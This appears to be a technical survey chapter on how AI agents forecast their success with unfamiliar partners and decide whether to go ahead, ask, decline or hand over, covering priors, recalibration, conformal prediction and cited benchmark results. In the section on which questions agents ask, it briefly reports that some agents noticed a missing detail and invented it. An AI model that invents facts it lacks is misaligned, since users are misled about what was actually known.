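An agent's forecast can be wrong with an unfamiliar partner because the agent is overconfident with everyone, because this partner is different, or for both reasons. Suppose the agent forecasts a 90% success rate with both a familiar partner, A, and an unfamiliar one, B, but succeeds in 80% of tasks with A and 40% with B. Its forecast is 10 percentage points too high with A and 50 points too high with B. The agent can use past results with familiar partners to correct the 10 points of bias common to both forecasts, but it can only correct the other 40 by learning something about B.

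### Learning from results with the partner

The simplest thing to learn from is how finished tasks turned out. The agent can treat its starting forecast as if it came from a certain number of earlier tasks, then add the results with the new partner:

forecast = (w × m + successes) / (w + tasks),

where m is the starting forecast and w is its weight, measured in tasks. Statisticians call this starting point a prior and write it as a beta distribution. Beta(8, 2) works like eight past successes and two past failures, so m is 80% and w is 10. Beta(1.6, 0.4) also starts at 80% but is worth only two tasks.

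| Results with the new partner | Prior worth ten tasks | Prior worth two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | 80% |
| One failure | 73% | 53% |
| 1 success in 5 tasks | 60% | 37% |
| 8 successes in 20 tasks | 53% | 44% |

After one success in five tasks, the heavier prior gives a forecast of (8 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 60%, and the lighter one gives (1.6 + 1)/(2 + 5) = 37%. If B's true rate is 40%, the forecast comes within 10 points of it after about 6 tasks on average with the lighter prior and about 30 with the heavier one. But with partners like A, the lighter prior lets a single failure move the forecast too far. The first task with such a partner has a one in five chance of failing, and a failure would lower the forecast to 53% even though the partner's true rate is 80%.

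The right weight depends on how much success rates differ between partners. If those rates follow a beta distribution, their standard deviation is

√(m(1 − m) / (w + 1)),

which is 12 points for the ten-task prior and 23 points for the two-task prior. A developer can work backwards from a cross-play table. In the invented one, the three designs used in development had success rates of about 84%, 80% and 60%. Their standard deviation is 13 points, which gives a weight of about 11 tasks. Including B raises the standard deviation to 20 points and cuts the weight to between four and five. A developer who had not yet tested with B would therefore have chosen a prior that learns about B too slowly. Success rates measured on only a few tasks have the opposite problem, because chance makes the partners look more different than they are.

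The agent should also give earlier results less weight when a detector signals a partner mismatch, since those results came from partners who mostly behaved differently. Cutting the weight from ten tasks to two leaves the forecast at 80% until the first new result arrives. If the developer knows how often tasks succeeded after earlier alarms, the agent can lower its starting forecast to that rate.

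This method needs reliable results, and a partner who mistakes failures for successes won't provide them. It also treats every task as equally hard, so five difficult tasks in a row can make a good partner look bad.

### Working out what the partner can do

Behaviour during a task can reveal more than its result. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, developed a method for working out a partner's abilities from what the team did. They call it Capability Estimation via Contextual Models (CE-CM). After each task, a robot goes through these steps:

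1. It draws 500 random guesses about its partner. Each guess is a list of abilities the partner has or lacks, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen.
2. For each guess, it simulates the plan the two of them would have followed in the task they just finished.
3. It compares each simulation with what actually happened and keeps the guesses that come close enough.
4. For each ability, it calculates the share of kept guesses that include it, counting those from earlier tasks. If the share is above half, it assumes the partner has that ability.
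5. It plans the next task for both of them on that basis, but carries out only its own part.

Abilities carry over between tasks, so the robot can plan how to move a blanket using what it learned while putting away plates. It does not need to train with many partners beforehand.

The first test used a simulated household, 20 abilities and two simulated human partners. One partner could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The other could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and living room. With both, the robot's error was close to zero within five tasks. The partner could overrule the robot when their plans conflicted. The share of actions the partner corrected started at about 75% and fell to below 5% with the less able partner and below 30% with the more able one. Some of the remaining corrections concerned the order of the work rather than who should do it.

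This test suited the method because the partner planned well and the robot knew its preferences, so each list of abilities led to one predictable plan. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, many plans work about equally well, and the robot's estimates were still wrong for 18% to 20% of ten abilities after five tasks. The robot gave its partners fewer impossible jobs, but the share of corrected actions hardly changed for two of the three types of partner.

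People were harder still. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 participants playing 225 games of Overcooked with some of their actions disabled. The participants rarely followed the plan the simulation predicted, so the method rejected almost every guess, including good ones. An extended version compares each guess with up to 50 plans and keeps it if any of them is close. This lowered the error from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39%, and from 46% to 27% for the three sets of disabled actions.

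Even the lower figures are not good. The two sets with errors of 29% and 27% each removed three of the ten abilities. A robot that assumed everyone could do everything would have done almost as well in those games, with an error of 30%. The researchers also worked from recordings, so the experiment does not show whether the estimates would have helped the robot work with these people.

CE-CM produces a list of abilities, but a developer could extend it to forecast success. The robot could simulate the next task once for each guess it kept, and use the share of simulations in which the team finishes as its forecast. This would supply the model of the current partner that was missing when an agent reran its simulations with a model that still described A. However, a partner who cannot carry plates may behave the same way as one who prefers not to. The difference matters for the forecast because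 a polite request might change the second partner's behaviour.

### When the team improves with practice

The chance of success with a partner can also rise as the agent gets to know them. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-6.1 in a version of Overcooked with six recipes. Each partner could make only two of them, and every recipe needed work from both players. GPT-6.1 had no training for this game and could not ask its partner questions. It played five episodes in a row with the same partner and received a summary of the earlier ones each time.

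GPT-6.1's success rate rose from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth, and averaged 33%. It did badly at first because it did not know what its partner could make, not because it had trouble cooking. It succeeded every time with partners that followed a fixed recipe, and 89% of the time with partners that adapted to it and could make everything.

The experiment did not collect forecasts, but a constant forecast of 33% would have been 17 points too high in the first episode and 13 points too low in the fifth. A forecast based on counts of past results would also have lagged. If the rate rose evenly, it averaged about 27% over the first four episodes, 19 points below the rate in the fifth. One remedy is to multiply the old counts by a number such as 0.8 before adding each new result, so that recent tasks count more. The forecast then follows changes faster but is noisier, because with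 a multiplier of 0.8 it uses the equivalent of at most five tasks.

An agent that Biswas and colleagues trained for the game averaged 77% with partners of this kind. They first trained a set of partners to adapt to players with fixed recipes, then froze those partners and trained the main agent with them. The agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while it watched its partner. The partner typically picked up an ingredient of its own after 12 steps if it could use the agent's, and after 29 if it couldn't. The delay is evidence of what the partner can use, so an agent could revise its forecast as well as its recipe long before the episode ends.

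The agent's first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of episodes. There were three types of partner, so an agent that guessed in the first of five episodes and remembered the answer afterwards would also reach 87%. Memory may therefore explain much of this result. After a wrong first choice, the agent succeeded in only 21% of the episodes in which it switched to a suitable ingredient, and in none of the others.

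Not every agent improves with practice. In a study with 25 people, one agent's success rate tended to rise over five episodes with the same person, while the success rate of another agent, trained with a different method called PACE, stayed flat. A forecaster therefore needs separate evidence for each agent of how quickly it learns about its partners.

### Removing a bias the agent has with everyone

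Recalibration means adjusting stated probabilities with a function fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. A common choice is Platt scaling, which works on log-odds. The log-odds of a forecast f are ln(f/(1 − f)), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. The adjusted forecast is the probability whose log-odds are

a × ln(f/(1 − f)) + b.

The developer chooses the values of a and b that best fit the adjusted forecasts to past outcomes. Lowering b lowers every forecast, and setting a below 1 makes the forecasts less extreme.

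Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of the tasks it gave a 90% chance of success, and in 30% of those it gave a 60% chance. A linear correction to the log-odds of its forecasts fits these results best with slope a = 0.95 and intercept b = −1.23. This correction lowers a forecast of 80% to 52%.

Temperature scaling is a simpler version of Platt scaling that leaves out b and divides the log-odds by a "temperature" T. With T = 2, a forecast of 80% becomes 67%. A forecast that starts above 50% never drops below 50% at any temperature, so this method cannot correct an agent that forecasts 80% and succeeds 40% of the time. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested had the same problem, so they would need Platt scaling or something similar.

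Neither method can improve discrimination. If a is positive, the adjustment keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. After recalibration, an agent that cannot tell its good attempts from its bad ones will have the right average forecast but still won't be able to tell them apart.

The combined AUROC can improve if the developer fits a separate adjustment for each partner. That improvement comes from knowing which partner the agent is working with, information that recalibration cannot provide.

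### Estimating confidence from the whole attempt

Improving discrimination takes more information than the stated forecast contains. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, take it from the record of everything the agent wrote during an attempt. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), uses the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words. It summarises them in 48 numbers, which cover:

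- how the probabilities changed from one step to the next
- how much they varied within a step
- what they were at the first and last steps
- how many steps the attempt took and how long they were.

A logistic regression then turns these numbers into a probability of success. It has only one weight per number, so it can learn from a few hundred attempts. In tests with 100 to 400 examples, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks that took the raw probabilities as input.

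The table shows results on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE). Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC.

| Source of the forecast | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Word probabilities at the last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
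| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC, with the less useful numbers removed | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on all three sets but hardly changed the AUROC. The small changes in AUROC probably arose because the researchers fitted a separate temperature to each part of the data. HTC improved both scores, so the record of the attempt contained extra information about success.

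The HLE result is less impressive than its ECE suggests. The Brier score was 0.090, which a constant forecast would also score if about 10% of the answers were right. The AUROC of 0.644 was only slightly above that of the agent's stated confidence. HTC therefore seems mainly to have learned that the agent usually fails on these questions. Temperature scaling could not make this correction because it cannot lower a forecast below 50%. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so very small calibration errors may not mean much.

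*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* tested HTC on three other models and three kinds of programming task. HTC's AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800, compared with 0.704 to 0.842 for the better of two methods that use the model's internal activations. One of these methods averages the activations from the points where the agent chooses an action, fits a logistic regression to them and then applies Platt scaling.

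Both approaches work only if the partner detectably affects the agent's own processing, and a partner that is confidently wrong may not. A developer could add measurements of the partner to the logistic regression's inputs, such as how often it corrects itself or how long it takes to reply, but fitting the regression would then require past attempts with partners that differed in those respects.

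### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A developer who can retrain the agent can teach it to state better forecasts in the first place. Hathidara had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its probability of eventual success with every action. The model attempted each task six times, and training rewarded each forecast f according to the outcome y of that attempt:

reward = 1 − (f − y)².

This is 1 minus the Brier score of a single forecast, so an agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. An agent with a 40% chance of success earns an average of 0.60 if it forecasts 80% and 0.76 if it forecasts 40%.

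The model trained for 120 rounds on household tasks in a text-based simulator. Hathidara tried four variants of the reward. With these variants, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the model still completed about 20% of tasks.

Much of the fall in Brier score came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average forecast dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted longer. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have scored 0.054, and the trained models scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

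Training also improved discrimination, which a constant forecast could not have achieved. The AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control model, trained only to complete tasks and write its forecasts in the right format, reached 0.71. The 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts led to success 49% of the time before training and 56% to 66% afterwards. The model improved mostly at recognising tasks it would fail.

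The exact formula for the reward seems to matter little. In a separate test on recorded attempts at a shopping task, six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when training did not reward the forecasts.

To use this method for partner shift, a developer would have the agent attempt the same task with several partners. The agent's incentive to tell them apart would be fairly weak. In the running example, with equal numbers of tasks for each partner, an agent that forecasts 60% for everyone scores an average of 0.76 per task, while one that forecasts 80% with A and 40% with B scores 0.80. If B appeared in only one task in ten, the difference would shrink to about 0.014, so the developer would probably have to include unusual partners more often in training than they occur in deployment.

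### Whether corrections carry over

Fitted corrections often fail when conditions change, though not always in the same way. Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC on one set of questions and applied it to another without refitting. The table compares the results with those from fitting HTC directly on the new set. The other sets are HotpotQA (questions that require several articles), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) and GAIA (tasks for a general assistant with tools).

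| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE (refitted) | AUROC (refitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |
| Seven sets together | GAIA | 0.118 (0.142) | 0.647 (0.686) |

The correction carried over well between two sets of factual questions, and fitting it on seven sets at once gave the best calibration on GAIA. When it was fitted on MMLU-Pro and applied to HLE, the forecasts were far too high, with an average error of about 50 points, but they still ranked the questions usefully, with an AUROC as good as after refitting. A developer could fix most of that error by lowering b, which requires only a few dozen outcomes. When the correction was fitted on SimpleQA and applied to GPQA, the ranking also got worse, which changing b cannot fix.

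The same distinction is useful with a new partner, B. If the agent's forecasts with B are too high but still rank the tasks correctly, a few results with B are enough to correct the forecasts. If the ranking is also wrong, the developer needs new information about B's tasks.

A correction can also stop working when the agent is trained further. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, fitted confidence estimators to a model, then applied them to the same model after it had learned by trial and error to use a search engine. For four methods that rely on records or activations from the attempt, including HTC, the AUROC on factual questions fell from 0.74–0.77 to 0.49–0.68. Of two methods that rely less on this data, one was almost unchanged at 0.66 and the other rose from 0.63 to 0.69.

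Changes in the answers and search results did not explain the whole drop in AUROC. For three of the methods, AUROC still fell in cases where the answers and search results were identical before and after training. Replacing the new model's reasoning with the old model's removed 11% to 52% of this remaining drop. An agent can therefore need a new correction after an update even if it gives the same answers as before.

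Ren and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no new outcomes. They stop each attempt just before the final answer, have the model answer five times, and measure how well the answers agree. Agreement predicted correctness before and after the extra training, so they use it to reorder the new model's forecasts. Across four sets of questions, their full method had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.704 without the reordering. Most of its advantage over earlier methods therefore came from using agreement when fitting the original estimator. About 64 new questions were enough for the reordering, but with only two, the AUROC fell to 0.631.

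A method that needs no outcomes would be useful with a new partner, but if B has misinformed the agent, the agent may give the same wrong answer all five times.

Corrections can also carry over to a different agent. Cao's outcome predictor, which uses Platt scaling, was far too confident about GPT-5-mini's success but worked well for most of the other coding agents. Cao also left out two agents at a time and applied one predictor to both. After adjusting for each agent's success rate, the predictor's calibration error typically differed between the two by only 1.8 points when it predicted success and 3.9 points when it predicted failure. Apart from the GPT-5-mini error, the only one that persisted in every check was for Claude Opus 4.6, where predictions of failure were about 11 points too confident. Developers can therefore use an existing correction as a starting point for a new agent,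 but they need to check it for that agent.

There is some evidence that trained forecasting also carries over to new settings. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents to be accurate and calibrated. They report that the improvement extended from a local training environment to noisy web searches and mathematics. They also found that searching the web made agents more overconfident, while running code helped correct their overconfidence. A partner's unverified statements seem more like web pages than program output, so an agent that relies on them may be overconfident for similar reasons.

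These experiments changed the questions, the agent or its training, but not the agent's partner, so they don't show whether a correction fitted with familiar partners works with unfamiliar ones. A developer could test this by leaving out each partner in turn, fitting the correction with the others and testing it on the one left out, as Cao did with agents. The results would show how often the correction fails and whether it gets the overall level of the forecasts wrong or their order.

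### Applying both corrections

The two corrections work together if the developer fits them in sequence. First, the developer fits a and b to results with familiar partners, giving each partner equal weight so that the most common one doesn't dominate. The developer then keeps these values fixed and learns one extra number for each new partner, which the agent adds to the log-odds of every forecast with that partner.

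For B, the extra number is about −1.79, because that lowers a forecast of 80% to 40%. It also lowers 90% to 60% and 70% to 28%, so easier tasks still get higher forecasts. This avoids mistaking a run of hard tasks for a bad partner. With only a few results, the number should stay close to zero, for the same reason that a prior gives some weight to earlier partners.

The agent may also be revising its own forecasts. Suppose it lowers its forecast from 80% to 60% after a few failures with B. If the developer's software still adds −1.79, the result is 20%, although the true rate is 40%. The agent has gone from overconfident to underconfident because both it and the software corrected for the same partner. To avoid this, the developer can collect forecasts from a fresh copy of the agent that has no information about B, and let only the software adjust for B. Alternatively, the developer can let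 the agent adjust its own forecasts and refit the extra number as they change.

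## Deciding whether to go ahead, ask or hand over

Once an agent has made a forecast, it can start the task, ask its partner a question first, decline, or hand the task to someone else. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of success under each option. An agent that is overconfident about a new partner will often get this comparison wrong.

### The value of each choice

Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point and declining a task scores 0. An agent that starts a task with a chance of success p then scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. The agent can also ask a question before it starts, such as whether the travel date is final, but asking loses 0.1 points. Partner A's dates are reliable, so asking leaves the agent's success rate with A at 80%. With partner B, it prevents half the failures, which raises the success rate from 40% to 70%.

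| Choice | Value with A | Value with B |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Ask, then go ahead | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

If the agent's partner model still describes A, the agent expects the values in the A column when it works with B. It goes ahead without asking because it expects +0.6 per task, and asking appears to reduce that by 0.1. Over 100 tasks with B, it loses 20, whereas asking would have gained it 30.

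Correcting the forecast to 40% fixes only part of the problem, because the agent also needs to forecast its chance of success if it asks. If it still thought the question was useless, it would decline and miss the +0.3. At these stakes, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.1/2, or 5 percentage points. An agent that forecasts over 95% will never ask, because no question could raise its forecast that much. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks were that high on average, though it usually failed.

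An overconfident agent may still ask. If it forecast an 80% chance of success without asking but expected the question to prevent half its failures, it would expect a 90% success rate and a value of +0.7 with asking, so it would ask.

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether its partner is like A or like B. If a share q of partners is like B, always going ahead is worth 0.6 − 0.8q per task and always asking is worth 0.5 − 0.2q. Asking is better once more than one partner in six is like B. Identifying every partner correctly would add at most about 0.08 per task to the better of these two policies, so a mismatch alarm may not be worth adding when a quick question prevents the same failures.

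The best choice also depends on the stakes. If a failure counted as −4 instead of −1, going ahead with B would be worth −2.0 and asking first −0.6, so the agent should decline or hand over the task. Handing over to a colleague who succeeds 90% of the time would then be better than declining, as long as calling them in subtracted less than 0.5.

### Relying on a partner the right amount

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* compares models' decisions about partners with the best possible ones. Its 324 scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, such as resolving conflicting advice and delegating work. Each one sets out how the partner behaves, what the model can do and what each action costs. The model makes three decisions in a row and sees the feedback from each before making the next. Because the rules are complete, the researchers could work backwards from the last decision to find the best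 policy. The expected total cost of an action is

immediate cost + Σ P(o) × V(o),

where the sum runs over the possible feedback o, and V(o) is the lowest expected cost of the remaining decisions after that feedback. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it reveals about the partner as well as for its immediate result.

| Model | All three decisions right | Unnecessary tests (32 scenarios) | Useful tests skipped (42 scenarios) | Both decisions right (36 pairs) |
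|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 29 |

Some errors came from replies that the scoring program could not read, not from poor judgement. Each such reply ended the scenario and counted as a mistake. This happened in at least 49 scenarios for Qwen3.8 27B and at least 41 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

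The two columns on tests come from 74 scenarios in which the model could pay to test either of two partners before one of them might change. In 32 of these, the best choice was to test neither. Models ran 108 unnecessary tests, all but one on the partner that would stay the same. The results for that partner would stay valid for longer, but they were still worth less than the fee. In 61 cases they were worth nothing, because they could not have improved any later decision. In another scenario, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later costs by an average of 0.046.

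The last column comes from pairs of histories that differ in the evidence about the partner. The best action changes between the two histories in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed their choice in all 31 and kept it in all five, but they did not always choose the best action. In one pair, the partner worked under a default contract and passed a quality check in one history but failed it in the other. The best response was to keep that contract after a pass and switch to a costlier, performance-based one after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance-based contract after a pass and a guaranteed one after a failure, so they paid for too much protection both times.

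An agent can therefore respond to evidence about a partner without responding correctly. If it lowered its forecast with B from 80% to 60%, it would still expect to gain 0.2 by going ahead, but it would still lose 0.2 on average.

Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner by working with it. In a route-planning scenario, booking the routes suggested by both advisers had a slightly lower expected immediate cost than following one adviser (1.837 versus 1.860). But following one adviser showed whether that adviser was reliable, while booking both showed only whether at least one route had worked. Over all three decisions, following one adviser cost less (8.681 versus 9.282). In the 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best first choice every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Yet when seven of these scenarios offered similar information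 as a paid audit, Sonnet bought it every time.

Models did not reliably make the right decisions even when they were given the exact probability of each possible state of the partner. Across 24 scenarios, this information led GPT-6 Luna to correct four decisions but get three wrong that it had previously got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five wrong that had been right. This result is less encouraging than that of the contract experiment, where models acted roughly rationally on their own forecasts, though the decisions there were much simpler.

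The benchmark ran each scenario once per model, and its prompts stated the partner's possible behaviours. An agent that meets B has to work these out for itself, so its decisions may well be worse than in the benchmark.

### Which questions agents ask

Asking B raises the success rate to 70% only if the agent asks about the right thing and uses the answer. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AppWorld-UL* with 516 tasks in nine simulated apps for activities such as shopping and email. They started with tasks that an agent could do alone, then removed a necessary detail, made part of the task impossible, or added a condition that required the user's approval. They therefore knew which questions the agent had to ask, and a simulated user answered those and deflected any others.

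The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed the task and asked everything necessary in 48.6% of cases, compared with 41.8% for an agent running on GPT-5.5. When the researchers gave the GPT-5.5 agent the user's answers in advance, it completed 78.1% of the tasks. When the simulated user refused to answer anything, it completed 12.8%. Removing the need to ask therefore eliminated about three-fifths of its failures, though newer models may be better at asking.

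Agents had asked all the necessary questions in the tasks they completed, which is unsurprising because an agent can rarely finish without the missing information. In the tasks they failed, they had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and over half of the questions they did ask were unnecessary, so they often knew to ask something but not what. Some noticed a missing detail and invented it. Others got a useful answer and then forgot an earlier requirement.

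The simulated user always knew the answer and gave it truthfully. A partner like B, who often changes travel dates, might give a date that is wrong an hour later, so asking B could help less than these results suggest.

An overconfident agent that asks only when its confidence falls below a threshold will ask too rarely. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports overconfidence in both models shown, with all three methods of measuring confidence and on all five benchmarks. Lowering the agent's confidence would make it ask more questions, but not necessarily better ones.

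An agent also can't choose between the alternatives from a confidence score alone. A forecast of 40% is a reason not to go ahead with B, but the agent could still ask, decline or hand over. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) found that agents using a single confidence score identified the right kind of response 58.3% of the time, compared with 91.7% when the prompt named the possible kinds of problem.

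Training can improve agents' choice of questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses software and database tasks that each contain three to five obstacles, and it penalises agents for asking unnecessary questions and for failing to ask necessary ones. Agents trained on this score asked more of the necessary questions, asked fewer unnecessary ones and completed more tasks.

### Robots that ask for help

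Some methods for deciding when to ask come with a statistical guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced an influential one called KnowNo, in which an LLM plans a robot's actions. At each step:

1. The LLM proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The LLM assigns a probability to each option.
3. The robot drops every option below a threshold.
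4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for producing sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. The developer collects N calibration cases, in which the right option is known, and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the LLM assigned to the right option. If the developer will accept a failure rate of ε, the cut-off score q is the kth smallest of these, where

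k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 19 calibration cases and an ε of 10%, k is 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option that the LLM gives a probability of at least 30%. Suppose someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the LLM gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 40%, the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 90% and 5%, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

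This works because the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank when placed among the 19 calibration scores. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the right option. The argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 20 cases is equally likely.

This guarantees that the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks on average, provided that it can carry out the chosen action and the person picks the right option whenever it is in the set. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and a stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration samples.

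The LLM's probabilities do not have to be calibrated, because the system asks more questions when the model is worse. On kitchen tasks with a target success rate of 85%, it asked for help 67% of the time with PaLM-2L and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5. The system can ask often even when the guarantee holds. In a food-sorting test with a 75% target, a robot arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of the trials.

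### How a new partner can break the guarantee

Suppose the calibration cases all come from partner A, who usually means the plastic bowl, while partner B usually means whichever bowl is nearest. The LLM will often give B's intended option a low probability. B's cases will therefore tend to have higher scores than A's, so a case from B is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among A's scores, and the set will omit the right option more than 10% of the time.

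*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to detect robot failures and lists changed operator behaviour among the reasons its guarantee may not strictly hold in deployment. Such guarantees can fail by a wide margin even when the task stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated prediction sets for language models answering alone. The share of sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74% when the models saw other agents agree on a wrong answer.

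Including B in the calibration cases helps the agent meet its target only on average across both partners. If nine-tenths of the cases come from A and one-tenth from B, the agent can meet a 90% target by succeeding in 95% of cases with A and 45% with B. B can also cause failures by choosing the wrong option when asked, because the person who gave an unclear instruction is often the one who has to clarify it.

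Much of the later work still assumes that calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution. *CoFineLLM* (2025), for example, fine-tunes the LLM together with the conformal method but draws its calibration scenarios from a single distribution. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a safety margin because the guarantee may fail when interacting agents change their policies. For an unfamiliar partner, a developer would have to decide in advance how large a change the margin should cover.

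Another approach adjusts the threshold as feedback arrives. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, studied robots that learn from a human expert who may change how they do the task. The robot puts an interval around each action it plans and asks for help when the interval is too wide. Whenever the expert shows the right action, the robot updates the width q:

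new q = q + (γ/p)(m − α).

Here m is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, α is the acceptable miss rate, and γ sets the size of the update. The robot divides by p, the chance of getting feedback at that moment, to make up for the times it gets none. If α is 10%, one miss widens the interval nine times as much as one hit narrows it, so the width settles where about one action in ten falls outside it.

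In one test, a robot arm had learned to wipe a line with a straight movement before the expert switched to a zigzag. The robot's intervals widened, it asked for more help than a robot using an earlier method, and it learned the new movement faster. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the expert behaves, but it covers only the long-run miss rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. An agent that does five tasks with B could finish them all before its threshold adjusts.

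### Stepping in when an attempt is going badly

An agent can also go ahead and change course if a monitor predicts failure. Accurate predictions are not enough to make this worthwhile, because an interruption can spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the change in the success rate as

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of those failures that succeed with it, and d is the share of successes that fail with it. Intervening helps if p is greater than d/(r + d).

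A small model trained to predict agent failure reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted that an agent would fail, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require information from several articles, these interventions reduced the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. On household tasks, where agents rarely succeeded without intervention, they had little effect or helped slightly. The largest clear gain was for Qwen-3-8B, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

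Suppose an intervention turns 40% of failures into successes and 20% of successes into failures. It helps if the failure rate is above one-third. In the running example, it would lower the success rate with A from 80% to 72% and raise the rate with B from 40% to 56%. A monitor that has proved useless with familiar partners could therefore be worth using with an unfamiliar one.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks, each run with and without intervention. The pilot would have to include partners like B. Its estimates of r and d also include chance differences between runs, since an agent can succeed once and fail the next time without any intervention. The overall change in the success rate is therefore easier to interpret than either number alone.

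### Preparing for the worst partner

If an agent can't learn about its partner in time, it needs a policy that works acceptably with many partners. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train an agent to maximize its worst-case score. Training alternates between improving the agent's policy and giving more weight to the partners with which it scores lowest. If training finds the exact solution, no other policy has a higher worst-case score with the training partners, and the agent's average score with any mix of them is at least that high.

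In the running example, an agent using this approach would ask every time. The worst result from asking is +0.3, compared with −0.2 from always going ahead, but with A, asking yields 0.1 less per task than going ahead. If it couldn't ask, the agent would decline every task, giving up 0.6 with A to avoid losing 0.2 with B.

Villin and colleagues also tried minimising the largest regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score with the same partner. If asking were impossible, an agent following that rule would go ahead, because losing 0.2 with B is a smaller regret than missing out on 0.6 with A.

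The table compares worst-case training with training on an equal mix of partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose to cooperate or defect in each of three rounds. In the cooking game, the players share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver.

| Game and training | Average, training partners | Worst, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
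| Dilemma, worst case | 7.69 | 3.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 |
| Dilemma, equal mix | 8.54 | 2.00 | 8.07 | 2.48 |
| Cooking, worst case | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Cooking, equal mix | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, protecting against the worst partner lowered the average score with the training partners by about 10%. Training had concentrated on a partner that always defects, so the agent never learned how to respond to cooperation. It scored 9 points below the best possible result with at least one training partner. Minimising regret was a compromise, with an average score of 8.23, a worst score of 2.26 and a largest regret of 3.79.

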